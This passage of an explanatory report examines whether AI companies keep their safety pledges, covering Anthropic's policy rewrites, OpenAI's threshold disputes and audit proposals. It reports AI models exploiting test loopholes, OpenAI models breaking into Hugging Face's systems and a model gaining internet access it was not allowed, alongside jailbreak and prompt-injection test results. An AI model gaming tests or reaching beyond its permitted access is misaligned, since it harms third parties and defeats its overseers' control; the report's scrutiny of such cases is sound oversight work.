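Gray Swan's tests are the most independent evidence here, because they measure models directly instead of relying on what companies publish. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In one test, models could get a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica. In another, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model was reading. Google's Gemini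 4 Argon did best on that test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. The two Google results come from different models, so a single rank for Google would be too broad.

The overall grade in the AI Safety Index is a poor guide to whether companies keep their promises. Only one of its 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts gave companies without a safety policy a slightly better grade for safety frameworks because they had signed relevant commitments. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul but never published the policy it promised, got a D- in that domain instead of an F, though the experts also gave it some credit for having a safety team.

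## When companies rewrite their own policies

A grade describes a safety policy as it stood on one day, and a company can change its policy whenever it likes. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of these revisions only clarified the wording, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

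### How trackers find a weakened promise

Anthropic makes old versions of its policy fairly easy to find. A web page links to all nine versions and logs most of the updates. For five versions, the company also provides a redline, a copy that marks deletions and insertions. The policy ends with a changelog in which the company describes each revision in its own words.

If a company replaces or deletes a policy file, copies held by outsiders preserve the earlier version. For example, ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* preserves a version with a single threshold for the abilities to replace an entry-level researcher and to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic later split that threshold in two, with different safeguards for each. The Midas Project also tracks changes to companies' policies. This kind of monitor saves copies periodically and uses software to compare each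 copy with the last, but a person still has to judge which edits matter.

Software that compares versions is less useful when a company rewrites its policy from scratch. Anthropic offers no redline for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the February 2026 rewrite, and one would have marked nearly every line. A tracker then has to check what happened to each of the old promises.

Changelogs save time, but the company chooses what to put in them. On its web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, as "minor updates" and announced a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The web page did not mention that Anthropic was also dropping an older commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic disclosed that only in the changelog inside the document.

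The changelog for version 3.0 is even less detailed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft", but its entry for the rewrite is two sentences and a link to an announcement. The announcement explains the main changes, but not all of them. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the basic safeguards, and to run exercises for situations such as a pause in training. Neither promise is in version 3.0, and the announcement doesn't mention their removal. GovAI noticed that radiological and nuclear weapons had also been dropped from the listed dangers without explanation. Anthropic may still do some of what it removed from the policy, since it now keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

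### The pause pledge before and after version 3.0

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights by most criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had planned ASL-4 for more dangerous models but left it largely undefined.

Version 2.2 set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

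1. Anthropic tests the model. If it can't show that the model is safely below a threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
2. It may use quicker interim measures, such as blocking certain answers, if they give the same level of assurance.
3. If those measures fail too, it withdraws the model from use or, where the problem is security, deletes the weights.
4. If another model in training turns out to be as capable, "we will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place.

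By February 2026 this procedure had little practical effect, because Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. Its more general promises still mattered because they covered ASL-4, for which it had not yet built the safeguards. Anthropic had described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It had also promised to specify the safeguards for each further threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

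Under an exception in footnote 17, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now in the second group.

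| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic promise for more dangerous models? | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Some measures of its own, plus industry-wide recommendations it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| When must it delay? | When the required safeguards are missing and interim measures won't do | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short |
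| What if a competitor is careless? | It may lower its requirements, under the conditions in footnote 17 | It has no duty to delay, unless it has a clear lead |
| What if the evidence is unclear? | It treats the model as having crossed the threshold | It uses its best judgement on whether the conditions for a delay apply |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, but the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks |
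| What does the public get? | Summaries of test and safeguard reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, with reasons for going ahead |

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic builds a model that could double the speed of AI progress but can't protect the weights from a hostile state's hackers. A rival has an equally capable model and worse security. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop such hackers, so it would have had to hold back unless it publicly invoked the footnote. Under version 3.0, neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has no lead and the rival has no strong safety measures. Anthropic could continue once it had explained in a Risk Report why the benefits justified the risk.

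Without the rival, Anthropic would have to delay under either version of the policy. Under version 3.0, however, that duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", so it would no longer have to delay if a competitor caught up, even if Anthropic's own security had not improved.

Anthropic has since softened this slightly. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest version in mid-November, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it. This may be sincere, but no tracker could show that a company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

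### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons. The first is that thresholds proved harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second is that governments had moved slowly on safety and turned towards competitiveness. The third is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, calls its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

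Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The first reason is weak support for dropping the pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, and it reports that it could do so at reasonable cost. The third has more force, since a promise to wait for a safeguard nobody can build is a promise to stop indefinitely. But the example proves less than it seems to. GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's SL4, one level below the one that RAND calls impossible. Anthropic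 moved SL4 into the industry-wide recommendations as well. (It had warned in version 2.2 that the most advanced models might need more than ASL-4.)

Another reason, according to GovAI, is that declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive duties under the old policy, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. I think this reason deserves more attention than it got.

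The public could then learn more from an honest declaration under a weaker duty than from a strict duty that the company avoids triggering. But such a declaration no longer obliges Anthropic to stop.

### Competitor clauses at the other companies

The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' actions. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The four cases differ, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

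The two texts confirm this for Anthropic. "Voided" fairly describes the general promise, although duties to delay remain in the two situations in the table.

Google DeepMind took a similar step a year before Anthropic. Its February 2025 policy, which contains the "may depend on" clause, also described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. The Future of Life Institute urges the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". But in December 2025, METR still found conditions in the company's policy for halting both deployment and development, so "weakened" describes the policy better than "voided".

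Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, from April 2025, lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's old footnote. METR found conditions for halting development in this policy too, so the pledge remains, with an exception.

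The finding is least certain for Meta, which in 2026 replaced the policy that contained its promise to stop development. The institute includes Meta in its finding, but its summary quotes neither policy, and its recommendations to Meta concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits. The finding may well be right, but checking it requires comparing the two policies.

Press accounts left out these differences. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, but Anthropic published a long explanation of its biggest retreat the day it made the change.

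According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other developers, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time. The institute points out that nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would judge. Without those definitions, trackers can't check whether the companies follow through.

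### Does a rewrite break the Seoul pledge?

The pause pledge that the companies made at Seoul has no exception for competitors.

The case that Anthropic has broken this promise starts with its own documents. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, but version 3.0 does not mention them. More importantly, Anthropic now plans for a situation that the Seoul text rules out. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models, and to explain why it is going ahead.

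Many people had also understood the pledge as binding. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

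Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, counters in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in his own name, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the comments there, one reader granted that an earlier piece on such pledges had discussed escape clauses, but pointed out that it also included a promise to delay "if needed". The reader thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

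The exception was originally narrower, which counts against the word "always". According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. That version of the exception was still in force when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of the policy to cover careless competitors.

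Anthropic's other defence is that a lone pause may not make the world safer. It could be right, because a pause by one of several equally advanced companies would delay only that company's models and leave the others on the market. GovAI accepts that the problem is real but argues that a pause would be a credible warning and could push others to act in a way that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would not. In any case, Anthropic's argument is only about whether the promise was wise. Companies already had competitors when they signed the text at Seoul, which made no exception for competition.

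On balance, the rewritten policy's text falls short of the Seoul pledge, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has broken the pledge in practice. The companies promised to set out a process under which they would continue developing or deploying a model only if its remaining risks stayed below their thresholds. Version 3.0 contains no such process for the most dangerous future models, except in the two situations where Anthropic must delay. The footnote in version 2.2 had a milder form of this defect, as do the competitor clauses in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies. A company would break the pledge in practice if it developed or deployed a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. A weaker text doesn't prove that a company will do this, and companies did pause some work in 2026.

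### Edits made when a rule was about to apply

Relaxing a rule looks worse a week before the rule would have cost the company money than years before it matters, when the company may simply have learned something. Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard is a good test case because the texts and dates are public.

Under version 2.1, ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights from insiders, and the only explicit exception was for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. It defined these as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still had to stop employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights. The main text continued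 to list "internal employees" as a threat, and the exclusion was in a footnote.

On 22 May, eight days after the edit, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them. If it had been unable to meet the older standard, it would have had to adopt interim measures or pause training models at least as capable.

Anthropic disclosed the change by publishing a redline and giving its reasons in the changelog, though it called the edit "a minor revision" on its web page. It argued that the main danger from such a model was many people using it without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The weakness in this argument is that a single thief could put the weights online, where many people could use them.

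The edit clearly weakened the standard, but the texts don't show whether Anthropic made it because it could not meet the old one. Anthropic may instead have read the standard more closely because it was about to apply it for the first time, and found requirements it considered pointless. To determine the reason, an outsider would need to know which controls on insiders were working on 13 May.

In a second case, Anthropic wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold, and the announcement did not mention the removal. This is less suspicious than the timing suggests, because crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause. Anthropic already had the required security, so it would only have had to make a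 written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to acceptable levels. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model on the same day as the warning, but dropping the threshold removed its duty to show that the risk was acceptable.

Anthropic has also changed rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that one set of tests was not designed to show the safety margin its policy required. In the new version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. It argued that rushing makes tests worse and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Both points are reasonable, and the lapses were small. Trackers know about the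 lapses only because Anthropic reported them, so a company that loosened the same rules without admitting any lapses would have looked better.

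## Comparing policies with what companies did

A tracker can show that a company weakened a clause by comparing two versions of its policy. To show that the company broke a clause, the tracker has to find the clause that was in force at the time, establish that the event that triggers it happened, and look for evidence that the company did what it had promised.

Some clauses are easy to check. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier model release. It released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and published the system card on 5 February, so it kept the promise for that model. xAI failed two equally simple checks in 2025, when it published the final version of its safety policy three months late and released Grok 4 without a system card.

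Most disputes are harder to settle. The company and its critics often agree on roughly what happened, but not on what the clause meant or whether the model had reached the threshold.

### What counts as evidence

System cards are the main source of evidence about what companies did, but each company writes its own and decides what to leave out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to redact or summarise its results, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card includes only a summary of an internal report on safeguards. Release dates are hard to dispute, but they can only settle simple questions.

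A company's admission is stronger evidence, because it has little reason to invent a failure. The two small testing lapses that Anthropic admitted in October 2024 are among the few undisputed breaches of a safety policy.

Employees know more about what a company does than outsiders do. Under OpenAI's policy, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate but not to publish its findings. Staff accounts therefore tend to reach the public through journalists, often anonymously. Officials also rely on these accounts. In August 2026, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes four unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests. Their account is a good reason to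 ask OpenAI questions, but readers can't check who they are or what they saw.

Incident reports can contain details that nobody else has, but the company under suspicion often writes them. For example, OpenAI reviewed its most serious incident of 2026 itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its board's safety committee.

### Promises without a usable clause

Sometimes a tracker can't find a clause to check. The best-known example is the pre-release testing that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Google DeepMind had given the UK AI Safety Institute early access, but the other three developers in Politico's report on that promise, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not.

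Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark responded that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Neither denied that there had been a promise. The newsletter concluded that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

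Readers then asked where the commitment was. One suspected it had never existed and Politico had passed on a garbled story. Another pieced together evidence from Sunak's speech, a press release and an article that named eight companies, and thought the companies had probably agreed to something verbally and then violated its spirit, but that nobody could accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. The newsletter's writers changed their opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

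The second reader seems right. Without a text of the promise, nobody can say whether it covered every model or how long before release the testers should have had access. In 2026, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.3-Codex to the British institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is evidence that OpenAI's practice has improved, but it doesn't show what the companies had committed to in 2023.

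A written policy can have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected the breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. If that was right, xAI could have exceeded its own threshold and released the model anyway without breaking a rule. (xAI's newest policy took effect after the institute had finished collecting evidence.)

When no policy clause covers a company's conduct, campaigners sometimes compare that conduct with the company's public statements. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares Sam Altman's support for AI regulation with OpenAI's lobbying to reduce AI rules in the European Union. Such a comparison can expose hypocrisy, but it can't establish a broken promise, because a general statement of support doesn't commit a company to any particular law.

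### Did the tests support the conclusion?

Most duties in a safety policy begin only when a model reaches a threshold. A company that tests its models badly, or interprets the results generously, may never trigger them. Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Safety Claims Analysis to look for this problem. He read companies' published test results and asked whether they supported the conclusion that the model was not too dangerous.

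Stein-Perlman announced the site in May 2025 and summarised his findings that June in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that companies reported strong results and then declared the model safe without explaining why.

For example, OpenAI reported results for o3 on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing the end of its usefulness, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't say what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

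Google DeepMind gave readers even less information for judging Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published scores from six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had given stronger safeguards, but a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

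Stein-Perlman also found signs that companies were not drawing out everything their models could do:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and on one set the model's success rate rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind recalculated its only test of AI research ability to give the model several attempts at each task. The score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.
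- On part of another test of AI research, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the model before it. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

These examples do not show that any company released a model above its threshold. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong. He also says he cherry-picked the examples of weak testing because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. His complaint about missing explanations is more reliable, since anyone can check the same system card for an explanation.

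The companies soon changed their argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities about three months after the first of them said so. They now relied on filters to stop misuse and on security to stop theft. Trackers therefore had to ask whether the safeguards worked, which is harder to judge from published test scores. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he planned to cover safeguards too, but he last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the system cards at the centre of the 2026 disputes.

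### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 triggered several duties at once. It kept one of them, and critics accuse it of ignoring another.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. But it was the first model to pass the pre-set marks on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one, it succeeded in 80% of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for the previous coding model. OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out High capability and applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

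Under the policy, a model at this level needs safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI kept this commitment by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding automated monitoring of conversations, tracking suspicious accounts, and requiring frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. It also gave clearer reasons than the ones Stein-Perlman had criticised, matching each test to a skill that serious attackers need and listing what the test couldn't measure.

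It is less clear how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on all six harmful requests in a set. They submitted 21 jailbreaks, of which six worked on all the requests and 14 worked on at least four. After about ten hours, the UK institute found a jailbreak that succeeded on about 78% of the test requests when it could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI said that none of the jailbreaks its own testers found was serious enough to block the release, partly because it had other layers of protection.

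OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's own Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. An outsider can confirm that the company had safeguards and followed its procedure, but not that the remaining risk was small enough.

The second duty concerns misaligned models. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its policy requires, and OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

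OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI argued that this requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, OpenAI called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

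The layout of the policy favours The Midas Project. OpenAI sets out its rules in a table, and the column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The condition appears only in the next column, where OpenAI explains the risk. OpenAI also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, under which it may require a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. GPT-5.3-Codex already counted as High in biology. If the cyber rule applied only to autonomous models, it would therefore add very little. (This comparison of the two entries is an independent reading of the policy, not The Midas Project's argument.)

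Stein-Perlman read the rule much as The Midas Project did, ten months before there was reason to dispute it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cyber capability. But he added "probably", so the text wasn't perfectly clear to a careful reader either.

OpenAI's interpretation fits the rule's purpose. The danger described in the explanatory column is that a model could get around OpenAI's controls and undermine its ability to manage every other risk, and a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to do that. The policy also lists a lack of autonomous capability as one way to argue that a model is safe from misalignment, so OpenAI might have satisfied the stricter reading by making that argument in a formal safeguards report.

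The evidence for such a report was thin, though. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some of its evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular, but CAISI saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report, because it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened.

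OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but it assumed there was no long-range autonomy even though it had no reliable way to rule that out. If it had assumed long-range autonomy too, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

On balance, The Midas Project's reading of the text is more convincing, though this doesn't show that the model was dangerous to use inside OpenAI. The case could also matter under California's SB 53. Nolan reported that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, raised the dispute again after a much more serious incident.

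### Had OpenAI already reached its highest threshold?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal cybersecurity test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High, and a more capable, unreleased model.

Critics said the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Johnston as saying that "a plain reading" of the threshold would put the models at Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that classification.

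A model can reach the Critical cyber threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Johnston acknowledged that the first definition is open to dispute, because the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. A break-in at one company also doesn't show that a model could do the same to many critical systems. The second definition fits the incident better and has no severity requirement, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the target well protected.

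OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not specifically mention the unreleased model from the incident, so the allegation about that model still had no clear public answer.

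The incident also weakened OpenAI's February defence. If its models had worked independently for days, as Nolan reported, OpenAI could hardly claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Even on its own reading of the policy, it would then have needed safeguards against misalignment for any large-scale internal deployment. The company later admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. This gap did not necessarily breach the policy, because a security test may not count as a large-scale internal deployment.

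### Astra and the duty to halt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of tasks remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

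Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the policy. That is true of the extra safeguards, which OpenAI must add during development for any model that has reached Critical or that it expects to reach that level. OpenAI announced new controls the day after its staff concluded that Astra might qualify. This is a second case in which the company acted on a written threshold, this time before it was sure the model had reached it.

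It is less clear whether OpenAI met the duty to halt. The policy requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, not until it has finished building them. If the August controls would meet that standard, the duty ended almost as soon as it began. If they would not, and the duty already applied in August, the Astra work that continued broke the rule. OpenAI didn't settle this in its two August posts. It could also argue that the duty began only with the formal designation in September, although in February it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the rules for High.

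OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by updating its policy sooner. When it published the policy in April 2025, it said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Stein-Perlman noted at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to that level. By 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The delay isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. But it meant OpenAI first faced its highest threshold without a published standard for what to do there.

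The restrictions on Astra's release are easier to observe than the controls on its development. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to those tools and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers will notice any interruptions, but they can't see whether OpenAI kept a training run isolated from the internet.

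### Which pauses did a rule require?

Astra was only one reason OpenAI paused work in 2026. The company stopped several other activities, some for longer than its policy seems to require. The table compares each one with the closest rule in the policy or, in one case, in the August post on pacing. The judgements in the last column are independent readings of those rules.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | Closest written rule | Did the rule require it? |
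|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Review safeguards that may not be working | No, it requires a review |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | Halt development at Critical until a standard exists | Partly, though the rule may have required more |
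| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Halt development at Critical | Only for any models at Critical |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Add safeguards if it expects a model to reach Critical | Unclear, because OpenAI did not give the expected level |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September | Pause an activity if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | No, it covers only the activity concerned |
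| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By November | No release until safeguards are sufficient | Probably, but OpenAI did not cite the rule |

The 11-day figure comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports OpenAI's own disclosure. OpenAI stopped the work after a model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have.

OpenAI largely improvised these responses, and it was fairly open about that. In the August post, it said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond" its current policy. It also said the stricter standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Outsiders can't check the cost, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could have kept more of this work going without clearly breaking its policy.

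OpenAI behaved better than its policy required, which counts against the view that a company will never slow down unless a rule forces it to. But the pauses are weak evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its promises, because it hadn't promised most of them. It chose when they began and what would end them. Where the written rules in the table didn't require a pause, OpenAI could decide against one in a later incident without breaking those rules.

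OpenAI has started to turn some of these measures into standing requirements. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also said that OpenAI now monitored all internal deployments in which models use tools.

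These promises are more useful to a tracker than a general willingness to pause, because each has a definite trigger. If OpenAI releases a model, it should have completed a review first. To check that, outsiders would need to see at least the review's date and conclusion, but OpenAI says only that its own advisory group and a board committee may examine its decisions.

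## Audits, inside access and laws

OpenAI promises to review each model before its staff use it, but the records that would confirm this are inside the company. Outsiders can see such records only if the company gives them access or the law forces it to hand them over. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some evaluators access, and California's attorney general took OpenAI to court.

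### What an auditor would look at

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for giving outsiders inside access to AI companies. The paper proposes that independent auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Unlike trackers, the auditors would see non-public information. Some of the paper's 48 authors come from groups that would do this kind of work, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

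An audit would ideally cover the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A company runs many models, and the public chatbot may be the safest of them. The company can loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in small steps when it operates other software. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed, and a thief could then copy the weights and run the model without safeguards.

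Auditors would therefore need much more than access to a model. Depending on how deep the audit goes, they would see versions with the safeguards switched off, testing logs, incident reports, meeting notes and records of who approved a release. They would interview staff and might also examine how the company's chips had been used, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. To protect the company's secrets, they could work on its premises or on laptops that it monitors. The company should not see the auditors' tests or train models on them.

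One proposed rule would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses them access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Trackers can't fairly do the same, because a company may have good reasons to keep information from the public. It has much weaker reasons to withhold that information from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### One claim at four levels

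Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be. Suppose a company says it tested a model before internal use, finishing the tests on 1 March and giving the model to staff on 3 March. In fact, one team had been using a nearly identical version since mid-February. The last column of the table applies the four levels to this invented case.

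| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal information, written statements from the company | A test report exists and its results look plausible. The dates rest on the company's word. |
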